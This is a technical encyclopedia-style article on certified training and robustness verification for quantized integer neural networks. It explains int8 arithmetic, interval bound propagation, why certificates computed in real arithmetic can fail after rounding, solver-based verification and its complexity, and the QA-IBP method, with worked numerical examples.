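# Certified Training for Quantized Neural Networks

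## Integer networks and robustness certificates

Certified training for quantized neural networks is a group of methods for building classifiers that run in small-integer arithmetic and come with a proof of robustness. For a given input, the proof shows that no change up to a stated size alters the class the network assigns. Engineers convert networks to integers because integer arithmetic uses fewer computing resources, but verification researchers have mostly studied networks that compute with real numbers. Rounding a network changes the function it computes, so a proof about the unrounded version need not hold for the rounded one. Certified training for quantized networks is therefore designed from the start to prove the robustness of the rounded version.

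A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple function to the sum, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs passed between layers are called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training means measuring the network's error with a number called the loss, calculating how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. These computations normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the resulting network is called the full-precision network.

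### From real numbers to int8

Multiplying, adding and moving data use most of the energy of running a network, and all three use less with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights and activations by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16 (Nagel, Amjad et al., *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, 2021). These savings matter on phones and in cars. Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks, according to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020).

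The usual format is int8, the whole numbers from −128 to 127. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that Google's mobile software adopted. An integer q stands for the real number

r = S · (q − Z)

where S is the scale and Z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for zero. To go the other way, divide by the scale, round, add the zero-point, and clamp the result to the range that the format can hold.

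With a scale of 0.05 and a zero-point of 0, the number 1.37 becomes 1.37 / 0.05 = 27.4, which rounds to 27. That integer represents 1.35, so the error is 0.02. For any number that fits in the integer range, the error from rounding to the nearest integer is at most half the scale, here 0.025. The number 7.0 does not fit, because it becomes 140, which saturates at 127 and converts back to 6.35. A larger scale would make room for 7.0 but would make rounding coarser for everything else.

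A whole layer works the same way. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced QA-IBP, write it in three steps. For one neuron with ReLU they come to this:

- Integer sum: a = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b
- Rescaling and rounding: m = ⌊a · M⌋
- Clamping: y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, m))

N is the number of bits in the output, so an unsigned 8-bit output has a maximum of 255, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. A layer may add thousands of products, so the sum needs more bits than its inputs, and the hardware keeps it in a 32-bit register. The middle step is requantization. Its multiplier M is the weight scale times the input scale, divided by the output scale, and engineers compute it once, before the network runs. The clamp at zero also acts as the ReLU, with no extra computation.

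Suppose a neuron receives the integers 40 and 27 at scale 0.05, which represent 2.0 and 1.35 (the second rounded from the earlier 1.37). Its weights are 50 and −30 at scale 0.01, representing 0.5 and −0.3, and its bias is 100, representing 0.05. The sum is 2000 − 810 + 100 = 1290. With an output scale of 0.016, M is 1/32, and 1290/32 is about 40.3, which rounds to 40 and represents 0.640. With the original 1.37 and real arithmetic, the neuron would give 0.639. The two rounding errors almost cancel here, but they need not in general.

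Real systems differ in details such as rounding. The QA-IBP equations round down, but Jacob and colleagues round to the nearest integer, and NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* rounds ties to the nearest even integer. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for makers of mobile hardware, warns that implementations may deviate slightly and so not match bit for bit.

### Quantizing after training or during it

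The easy way to get an integer network is post-training quantization. Engineers train the network in full precision, run a few hundred unlabelled images through it to measure its activation ranges, then choose the scales and round. This is often enough. Nagel and colleagues quantized a ResNet18 network to 8 bits this way, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 69.68% to 69.60%.

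Rounding can also severely reduce accuracy. MobileNetV2, a compact network made for phones, fell from 71.72% to 0.12% when it was rounded without preparation, and recovered to 70.92% after the ranges of its weights were evened out and the biases corrected to match. Jacob and colleagues had already identified the likely cause in small networks. Weights in different channels of one layer can differ in range by more than a factor of 100, and if all the channels share one scale, the small weights round to almost nothing.

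Quantization-aware training keeps the weights in floating point so that small updates can accumulate, but rounds weights and activations in every forward pass as the device would. The loss therefore measures the error of the rounded network. In experiments by Nagel and colleagues, this training raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2 with 4-bit weights and activations from below 1% to about 66%.

Rounding prevents gradient descent from training an integer network directly. In the small neuron above, every sum from 1280 to 1311 gives the output 40, so the derivative is zero across that range, and it is undefined at the jump to 41. The standard solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 in the backward pass. Where a value has saturated, the derivative is still zero, so no gradient passes back through that neuron.

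Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it "clearly a biased estimator". Its gradient has the right sign for a single layer but may not when propagated through several layers. The justification for using it is mainly that it works in practice.

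### What a certificate asserts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network misclassify it. The radius ε limits the change, usually by allowing each pixel to move by at most ε (a bound on the L∞ norm). Attack programs search within this limit for a change that causes a misclassification. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back inside the allowed range.

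When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, one may still exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They attacked a digit classifier on an image of an eight, and 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts found no adversarial perturbation within a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that makes the classifier label the eight as a two.

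A certificate proves that no allowed change to an input can make the network misclassify it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, formulates this as finding the smallest margin over all allowed inputs, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If that minimum is above zero, no attack exists. Finding the exact minimum takes a very large amount of computation in the worst case (the decision problem is NP-complete), so many verifiers compute a lower bound on it and check whether the bound is positive.

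A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose predicted class an attacker can change. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that certifies nothing is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define completeness as requiring only that a verifier accept every robust input, and they point out that an ordinary attack search meets this definition if it declares robust every input it fails to break. Some verifiers are sound only with a stated probability, say 99.9%, which lets them handle much larger networks.

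Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a sound verifier certifies at the stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because an image counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time on it. It is therefore a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

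*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) shows how far certified accuracy can fall below accuracy under attack. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained against PGD attacks withstood strong attacks at radius 0.3 on 93.83% of test images. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on most test images, but the verifier could not prove it. Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness can be proved, and the simplest such method in the benchmark reached a certified accuracy of 93.80%.

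### Interval bound propagation

That method is interval bound propagation, IBP. Gowal and colleagues made it practical for large networks. Instead of one number per neuron it carries a lower and an upper bound, starting from the image with ε subtracted and added at every pixel. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the convenient form is the midpoint μ and the radius r of each interval:

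μ = (upper + lower) / 2,  r = (upper − lower) / 2

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The matrix |W| holds the absolute values of the weights, because the worst case for a negative weight is at the opposite end of the input's interval than for a positive weight, and both ends are equally far from the center. For ReLU, the new bounds are the ReLU of the old bounds.

In real arithmetic, the earlier neuron outputs 0.645 for inputs 2.0 and 1.35. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the output interval has a radius of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the output lies between 0.565 and 0.725. These bounds are exact for a single neuron, but they become too wide over several layers because IBP ignores dependencies between neurons. If two neurons both copy the same input, their difference is always zero, yet IBP subtracts their intervals as if they varied independently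 and bounds the difference by plus or minus twice the radius.

IBP certifies the image if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score. Merging the subtraction of scores into the last linear layer gives a tighter bound, because IBP then bounds the margin directly.

The same bounds give a training loss. Gowal and colleagues build an imaginary worst-case output in which the correct class gets its lower bound and every other class its upper bound, and feed it to the ordinary classification loss ℓ. The full loss mixes this with the loss on the clean image:

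L = κ · ℓ(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, reaching 1/2 in the experiments. Training reduces the worst-case term, which is an upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation can produce. Training against PGD instead reduces the loss from the perturbations PGD finds, which is only a lower bound on the maximum loss.

Nobody has found a training signal that clearly beats these bounds, even though they are loose. The network adapts during training until the bounds fit it tolerably well, and a pass with IBP takes only about as much compute as two ordinary passes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise find that IBP-based methods give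 the best current results. Several of these methods deliberately train on an unsound loss, for example by propagating a smaller box placed around an adversarial example found by PGD. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier produces them after training.

The radius has to grow gradually. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out why. In a freshly initialised network, each layer multiplies the average width of the intervals by

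(n / 2) · E|w|

where n is the number of inputs to a neuron and E|w| the average size of a weight. Under a common recipe for random starting weights this factor equals √n / 4, which for a layer with 32,768 inputs is about 45. After a few layers the bounds are useless, and training diverges or settles on a degenerate solution. At radius zero, on the other hand, the intervals have no width and the loss is the ordinary one. So training starts there and raises ε in small steps while the weights adjust.

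An earlier method spent 900 of its 2,000 passes through the training data on this warm-up. Shi and colleagues chose starting weights that make the factor exactly 1, added batch normalization (which rescales each layer's values), and penalized loose bounds. Their method needed 160 passes in total. They also noticed that IBP training tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that outputs zero over its whole interval has perfectly tight bounds, and that switching off too many hurts accuracy.

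### Units of the radius

Papers measure ε in different units. Work on full-precision networks usually scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, while work on quantized networks often uses the image's 8-bit levels, which run from 0 to 255. Dividing an ε given in levels by 255 converts it to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Radius on the 0-to-1 scale | Pixel levels | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 ≈ 0.004 | 1 | QA-IBP experiments; Tiny ImageNet |
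| 2/255 ≈ 0.008 | 2 | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
| 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4 | QA-IBP experiments |
| 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 | CIFAR-10 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | MNIST |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | MNIST |

When pixel values are restricted to whole levels, the last two rows allow changes of at most 25 and 76 levels. An MNIST result "at ε = 4" in a paper on quantized networks therefore allows a perturbation about a nineteenth the size of one "at ε = 0.3", although 4 is the larger number. Lechner and colleagues define robustness against changes strictly smaller than ε, which would allow no change on whole levels at ε = 1. However, the interval their algorithm propagates includes both endpoints, so their radius of 1 means one level up or down.

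The norm also determines how much change a radius allows. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses the same radius of 0.3 on MNIST, but applies it to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so changing a single pixel by 0.3 reaches the limit. A per-pixel radius of 0.3 allows all 784 pixels to change by that much at once, which is a Euclidean length of 8.4.

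### Which network the certificate describes

The IBP formulas above assume real numbers, which no device computes with. Henzinger and colleagues say that a trained network's arithmetic must be specified before one can prove anything about the network. The same weights define different functions in real arithmetic, 32-bit floating point and 8-bit integers, and a property of one may not hold for another. Quantization-aware training adds a fourth function, the floating-point simulation of the integer network used during training.

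The versions also accept different inputs. Around a given image, the real-valued network has infinitely many allowed perturbations, while the integer network can receive only those that lie on its grid. A real-valued certificate thus covers more inputs than the device can receive, but for a function that the device does not compute. Most verifiers target the real-valued version, so readers of a certified accuracy for a quantized network need to check whether the verifier bounded the function that runs on the chip.

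## Why a floating-point certificate can fail after quantization

A robustness certificate for a full-precision network may not hold after rounding, even if the integer format is fine. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) were the first to show this, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*. Rounding can make a robust network attackable, or the reverse. Robustness also does not change monotonically with the number of bits, so a proof at 10 bits does not establish whether the network is robust at 8.

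Their networks use fixed-point numbers, a simple kind of quantization whose scale is a power of two. With one, two and three fractional bits, the format holds multiples of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so 5/16 (0.3125) rounds to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 respectively. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever this number is above 0.3. It outputs "yes" for the exact value and for the one-bit and three-bit values, but "no" for the two-bit value. More bits lower the largest possible rounding error, but the decision depends on which side of 0.3 the rounded number falls, and that can switch back and forth as the grid gets finer.

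The three-bit result also depends on the rounding rule, because 5/16 is exactly halfway between 2/8 and 3/8. Rounding halves up gives 3/8. Rounding halves to the nearest even integer, as NVIDIA does, gives 2/8, and then the three-bit classifier also outputs "no".

### A network that fails only at two bits

To show that the same problem affects robustness, not just a single number, Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input, four hidden neurons in a chain, and two outputs. The bottom output copies the input. The top output is the value computed by the chain, which is constant because the input enters the chain with weight zero. All the weights and biases are exact even with one fractional bit, so the only errors come from rounding the intermediate results, which are rounded down.

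| Step in the chain | Three bits (and real arithmetic) | Two bits | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the bias 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 (top output) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the input is 3/2, the radius is 1, and the top output represents the correct class. The bottom output can rise to at most 5/2. The top output is 3 at three bits and 4 at one bit, so the network is robust at both precisions. At two bits the top output is 2, and an attacker can change the class by raising the input to 5/2. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would certify this input, but the certificate would be false for the two-bit network.

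Robustness at a lower precision also does not guarantee robustness at a higher one. Around the input 9/2 with a radius of 2, the bottom output is the correct class and never falls below 5/2. The two-bit network is robust there, but attacks exist at one and three bits. An attack that works at one bit may also fail at three. The input 7/2 changes the class at one bit, where the threshold is 4, but not at three bits, where the threshold is 3.

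### How often real-valued verification was wrong

The small network proves only that such cases exist. To see how common they are in a trained network, Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in floating point, then rounded it to total widths of 6 to 10 bits. Of its 890 neurons, 784 were input pixels and only 106 did any computation. They checked 300 test images, 200 at radius 1 and 100 at radius 2, with an exact method that models the integer arithmetic bit by bit, and compared the results with those of Reluplex, a verifier for networks over the real numbers. At least one method timed out on 56 images, leaving 244 for the comparison.

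| Bits | Clean accuracy | Proved robust over the reals, but attackable | Attackable over the reals, but robust | Wrong in total | Median time of the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 28.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 8 h 58 min |

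Much of the 28.3% at 6 bits is due to lost accuracy. The paper defines robustness relative to the network's own prediction, but its percentages follow clean accuracy so closely that misclassified images seem to count as attackable. If they do, at least 21 of the 25 percentage points of false proofs come from images that the 6-bit network misclassifies without any perturbation. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal those failures.

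At 8 bits, the width that matters most in practice, the real-valued verifier was wrong on 8 of 244 images, and 7 of these errors were false proofs. At 10 bits it was wrong on 2. These are small counts from one small network, so the rates may not transfer to others, but they do show that the problem shrinks quickly with extra bits and remains at 10. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, the same back-and-forth pattern as in the constructed example.

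Attacks were no more reliable than proofs. Among images that could be attacked in both versions, a fifth of the attacks found on the real-valued network failed on the 10-bit one. A gradient-based attack aimed directly at the quantized networks did better but still missed some attackable images, including more than a tenth of them at 7 bits (1.6% of all images).

Rounding can change properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the most that changing only a student's gender could change the predicted score. The bound was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

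Later studies found no simple rule for how quantization affects robustness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, found that using more bits in quantization-aware training could greatly improve robustness while accuracy stayed about the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, compared networks before and after quantizing them with PyTorch. The original networks were more robust at small radii, but the quantized versions resisted attack better at large ones.

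### Writing the network as a bit-vector formula

The exact method hands the question to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Here the variables are bit-vectors, strings of bits with a fixed length, and the formula can use the operations of a processor: addition, multiplication, shifts and comparisons. It has three parts, joined by "and":

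- every input pixel lies within the radius of the original image;
- every neuron's value follows from the previous layer by the network's integer arithmetic;
- some other class scores higher than the correct one.

Any values that satisfy all three parts are an attack. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the input is robust. The method is therefore sound and complete for the integer network.

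The neuron worked through earlier, with weights 50 and −30, bias 100 and multiplier 1/32, becomes three equations:

a = 50x₁ − 30x₂ + 100

m = a shifted right by 5 places

y = 0 if m < 0, 255 if m > 255, and m otherwise

Shifting right by five places divides by 32 and rounds down, exactly as the hardware does. The variable that holds the sum must have enough bits to avoid overflow. The product of two B-bit numbers needs 2B bits, and adding k products needs about log₂ k more, so an 8-bit neuron with 784 inputs requires a 26-bit sum.

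The way the formula arranges a neuron's additions strongly affects how long it takes to solve. Hardware adds the products one after another, and a formula that copies this has 783 additions in a row for a neuron with 784 inputs. Splitting the sum repeatedly in half gives the same result with additions only ten levels deep. With the sequential sum, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits and reached its 16-hour limit at every larger bit width. With the balanced sum, it took 18 minutes at 6 bits and finished at every width, with an overall median of 3 hours 41 minutes. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

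*Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes a similar sensitivity in a newer solver, Bitwuzla. Negative numbers slowed it down so much that the researchers rewrote each sum to multiply only non-negative numbers and subtract once at the end.

Network size was the main limit on verification. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, Giacobbe and colleagues could still prove robustness for 99% of the tested images at 6 bits, but every instance timed out at 7 bits and above.

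### A thousandfold speedup, mostly from intervals

Henzinger and colleagues keep the solver and simplify the formula. They first run interval bound propagation on the integer network, then use the bounds in two ways.

Suppose the inputs to the small neuron are 40 and 27 and each can change by up to 2. The sum then lies between 1130 and 1450, and after the shift the output lies between 35 and 45. Because the output can never reach 0 or 255, the formula can omit both branches of the clamp, which leaves the solver with one less decision to make. With these bounds, 12 bits are also enough for the sum, whereas the general rule would reserve 18.

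Another simplification is to reuse multiplications. If a neuron's output goes to one neighbour with weight 3 and to another with weight 6, the second product is the first shifted left by one bit. Such coincidences are common in low-bit networks because they have so few possible weights.

The test used a 6-bit MNIST network with the same layer sizes as before, but trained with quantization-aware training. The median time per solved image fell from 8,803 seconds to 5. Part of this came from a newer SAT solver inside Boolector (the component that handles the formula after it is reduced to true-or-false variables), which by itself cut the old encoding's time to 2,798 seconds. The simplifications therefore contributed a factor of about 560. If anything, this understates their effect, because the medians leave out timeouts and the new method also solved harder cases. At radius 4, the new method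 solved 54 images (56%), while the original solved none.

Switching the techniques off one at a time showed where the gain came from:

| Version | Images solved | Total time on solved images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without shorter bit-vectors | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without removal of dead branches | 88 | 83.2 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

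Nearly all of the improvement came from finding neurons whose behaviour the intervals already determine. The solver performed well when few undetermined neurons remained.

The next step was integer programming, in which a solver searches for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Extra yes-or-no variables record which piece of the clamp applies. Zhang and colleagues report that their tool QVIP was two orders of magnitude faster than the improved bit-vector method on networks of 858 to 894 neurons with 4 to 10 bits.

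Huang and colleagues then encoded the quantization scheme that PyTorch uses, including its zero-points and rounding to the nearest integer, whereas earlier tools had assumed simpler arithmetic. In their tool, interval analysis settles many cases at small radii, an attack search settles many at large radii, and an integer program handles those in between. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the tool proved 88% of 100 test images robust at radius 4. At radius 8, it proved 16% robust and left 82% undecided after 30 minutes each, though this radius is only about a tenth of the 0.3 common in full-precision work. Running 20 threads in parallel gave less than a 10% improvement.

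### Is verifying an int8 network harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the slowness by proving that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, although finding one may take very long. Most theorists expect PSPACE to be strictly harder than NP. The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on int8 networks.

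The construction turns a logical statement into a network. An example is "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where each variable is 0 or 1. The network represents each variable as one very wide number, with one bit per case. The number for x is 01, covering x = 0 and x = 1. The attacker chooses the number for y, and the output condition requires it to differ from x in every position. The choice y = 10 meets the condition, so the statement is true. In general, a statement with k "for every" variables needs numbers 2ᵏ bits wide. The network's description still stays short, because writing down the width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits.

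A puzzle with 30 such variables would need neurons about a billion bits wide, while an int8 neuron can handle only three variables. The construction also relies on output conditions that combine whole numbers bit by bit, whereas robustness only requires comparing scores. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are more expressive than the usual ones.

For int8 networks, a more direct argument shows that deciding whether an attack exists is in NP, the same class as for real-valued networks. A proposed attack on an MNIST network is a list of 784 pixel values. Checking it requires confirming that each pixel is within the radius and running the network once.

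Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out the full classification and corrected what they call a widespread misunderstanding of the earlier result:

| What the verifier receives | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A network with exact rational weights | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| A network that is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
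| Exact weights, plus a fixed-point format to apply | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, plus a floating-point format to apply | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard; PSPACE-complete if the exponent width is fixed |

Robustness of a finished int8 network belongs in the second row, under linear conditions. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer conditions rather than to quantization. But the jump seems to require both, because in their table bit-level conditions alone leave the problem for an already quantized network in NP. The result also applies only to feedforward networks. For graph neural networks, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) puts the problem in the harder class even with linear conditions.

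Two problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time to solve in practice. In a real-valued ReLU network, once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved quickly with linear programming. In an integer network, rounding remains even after every clamp is fixed. Each activation is a step function with many steps, and the verifier still has to search over whole numbers. This probably explains the gap better than the PSPACE result does. Huang and colleagues found more undecided cases with their quantized networks than with the real-valued originals.

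### From faster solvers to easier networks

At 3 hours 41 minutes per image, certifying MNIST's 10,000 test images would take about four years of solver time. The improved bit-vector method averaged 90 seconds on the images it solved. At that rate the full test set would take about ten days, plus the time spent on images that time out, for a network with only 106 computing neurons. Lechner and colleagues point out that solvers of this kind also do not run on GPUs, the hardware that made neural networks practical.

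The experiments with the techniques switched off suggested training the integer network to have tight interval bounds. Verification was fast when these bounds settled most neurons in advance, and their tightness depends on the weights. Training only for accuracy does not aim for tight bounds, but certified training had already produced full-precision networks that have them. Using it for the integer network moves most of the computation into training, which runs on GPUs and happens once. When Lechner and colleagues tried this and added a complete search, the search settled only a few images that the interval bounds and a simple attack had not.

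## How QA-IBP trains on integer bounds

QA-IBP runs interval bound propagation on the network's integer arithmetic, so its bounds include the rounding and clamping that can invalidate a full-precision certificate. Training adjusts the weights so that the bounds prove robustness for as many training images as possible.

### Two bounds for every neuron

Lechner and colleagues replace each integer layer with a pair of functions, one for the lower bounds of its neurons and one for the upper bounds. Suppose a neuron's inputs xⱼ lie between lⱼ and uⱼ. With M the rescaling multiplier and N the number of output bits, as before, the bounds follow in four steps:

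- Midpoints and radii: μⱼ = (uⱼ + lⱼ) / 2 and rⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ) / 2
- Integer sum: a⁻ = Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ + b − Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ and a⁺ = Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ + b + Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ
- Rescaling and rounding: m⁻ = ⌊a⁻ · M⌋ and m⁺ = ⌊a⁺ · M⌋
- Clamping: y⁻ = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, m⁻)) and y⁺ = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, m⁺))

The first two steps are ordinary IBP, and the last two apply the integer network's own operations once to each bound. A midpoint may be a half-integer, such as 43.5 for the interval from 42 to 45, but a⁻ and a⁺ are still whole numbers. The midpoint form needs two matrix multiplications instead of the four needed to compute the two ends directly, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, the first version of the IBP paper.

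In this example, a network takes two pixels with values 100 and 60, and the perturbation radius is 4. Its one hidden neuron h has weights 3 and −2, a bias of 10 and a multiplier of 1/4. The correct class A gets the score 2h + 5, and the other class B gets h + 30.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Value on the clean image | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 96 | 100 | 104 |
| Second pixel | 56 | 60 | 64 |
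| Sum | 170 | 190 | 210 |
| Neuron h | 42 | 47 | 52 |
| Score of A | 89 | 99 | 109 |
| Score of B | 72 | 77 | 82 |

The radius of the sum is 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 20. Dividing the two ends of the sum's interval by 4 gives 42.5 and 52.5, which round down to 42 and 52. Both lie between 0 and 255, so the clamp doesn't change them. A's lowest possible score is 89 and B's highest is 82, which certifies the input with a margin of 7.

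Ordinary IBP on the same weights would ignore the rounding and bound h between 42.5 and 52.5. That lower bound is wrong for the integer network, because the pixel values 96 and 64 give h = 42. The lower bound on A's score would then be 90, although the score can be 89. If B had a constant score of 89, ordinary IBP would certify an input on which the two integer scores can tie.

Lechner and colleagues issue a certificate only if the lower bound of the predicted class is strictly above the upper bound of every other class. Their networks break ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, but the certificate does not depend on this rule because the inequality is strict.

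### Soundness

The bounds are sound if every value that a neuron can take lies between them. The proof goes through the operations in order.

Each input to the sum is xⱼ = μⱼ + dⱼ, where dⱼ is at most rⱼ in size. The sum then differs from its midpoint by Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ, which is at most Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ in size, so the sum lies between a⁻ and a⁺. It equals a⁺ when every dⱼ is rⱼ where the weight is positive and −rⱼ where it is negative, and it equals a⁻ when these signs are reversed. The linear step therefore adds no looseness of its own, as long as the inputs can vary independently.

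Multiplying by a positive M and then rounding down preserves order, so if p ≤ q, then ⌊pM⌋ ≤ ⌊qM⌋. Clamping also preserves order, so a sum between a⁻ and a⁺ must give an output between y⁻ and y⁺. The same argument works for rounding to the nearest integer, which preserves order however ties are broken, if the bounds use the same rounding rule as the network.

An activation function needs the same property, so Lechner and colleagues allow only monotone ones, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The absolute value would not work, because its values at the ends of an interval may not bound its values in between. On inputs from −2 to 3, its values at the ends are 2 and 3, but its value at zero is 0.

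The same argument applies to each later layer, whose input box is the previous layer's output box. Since the first box contains every allowed image, the last box contains every combination of scores that an attacker can produce. It usually also contains impossible combinations, because the inputs to later layers do not vary independently. These extra combinations make the method fail to certify some robust inputs, but they cannot produce a false certificate.

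The first box may also be larger than necessary. The published equations set it to the pixel value plus and minus ε, without cutting it off at 0 and 255. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black (0), so at radius 4 their intervals would run from −4 to 4. Since no real pixel is negative, cutting these intervals off at 0 would halve their width and keep the bounds sound.

### Merging the last layer into the margin

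In the example, the margin of 7 is lower than any margin the network can actually have. It combines a score for A computed with h = 42 and a score for B computed with h = 52, but h has only one value at a time. Subtracting the scores first avoids this:

(2h + 5) − (h + 30) = h − 25

Since h is at least 42, the margin is at least 17. The pixel values 96 and 64 give exactly 17, so this bound cannot be improved.

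The merged bound treats the difference between two scores as one more neuron, whose weights are the last layer's row of weights for one score minus its row for the other. Lechner and colleagues take this step from the full-precision method. In the example, the separate bounds certify the input up to a radius of 5, and the merged bound certifies it up to 17. At 18, h can fall to 25, which makes the scores equal.

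Merging assumes that the network compares the unrounded sums of its last layer. If the network first rescales both scores by 1/8 and rounds them down, scores of 89 and 88 both become 11, so a positive margin becomes a tie. With this rescaling, a merged bound of at least 8 would still guarantee the order, unless both scores saturate.

### A loss on violated margins

QA-IBP trains on the amount by which the bounds miss a certificate. For an image of class j the loss is

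L = Σ over i ≠ j of (yᵢ⁺ − yⱼ⁻) · 1[yⱼ⁻ ≤ yᵢ⁺]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is a hinge loss. A class contributes nothing once the bounds rule it out, and otherwise contributes the size of the shortfall. With merging, the upper bound on the difference between the two scores takes the place of yᵢ⁺ − yⱼ⁻.

At radius 4, the example's loss is zero. At radius 20, the lower end of the sum is 3 × 80 − 2 × 80 + 10 = 90, so h can fall to 22. The merged margin is then −3, and the loss is 3.

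Unlike the full-precision loss of Gowal and colleagues, the QA-IBP loss has no term for the clean image. When every margin bound is positive, the clean image must be classified correctly, since it lies inside the box. But when some bound is not positive, the same loss can come from an image the network misclassifies or from one it classifies correctly with loose bounds.

Gowal and colleagues also found that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gave higher certified accuracy than a hinge loss or its smooth version, softplus. Unlike the hinge loss, cross-entropy keeps rewarding a wider margin after the image has a certificate. They trained ten networks for each combination of loss and last layer on MNIST, at the very large radius of 0.4, and report the median share of test images without a certificate:

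| Training loss and last layer | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, separate scores | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus, merged | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy, separate scores | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy, merged | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

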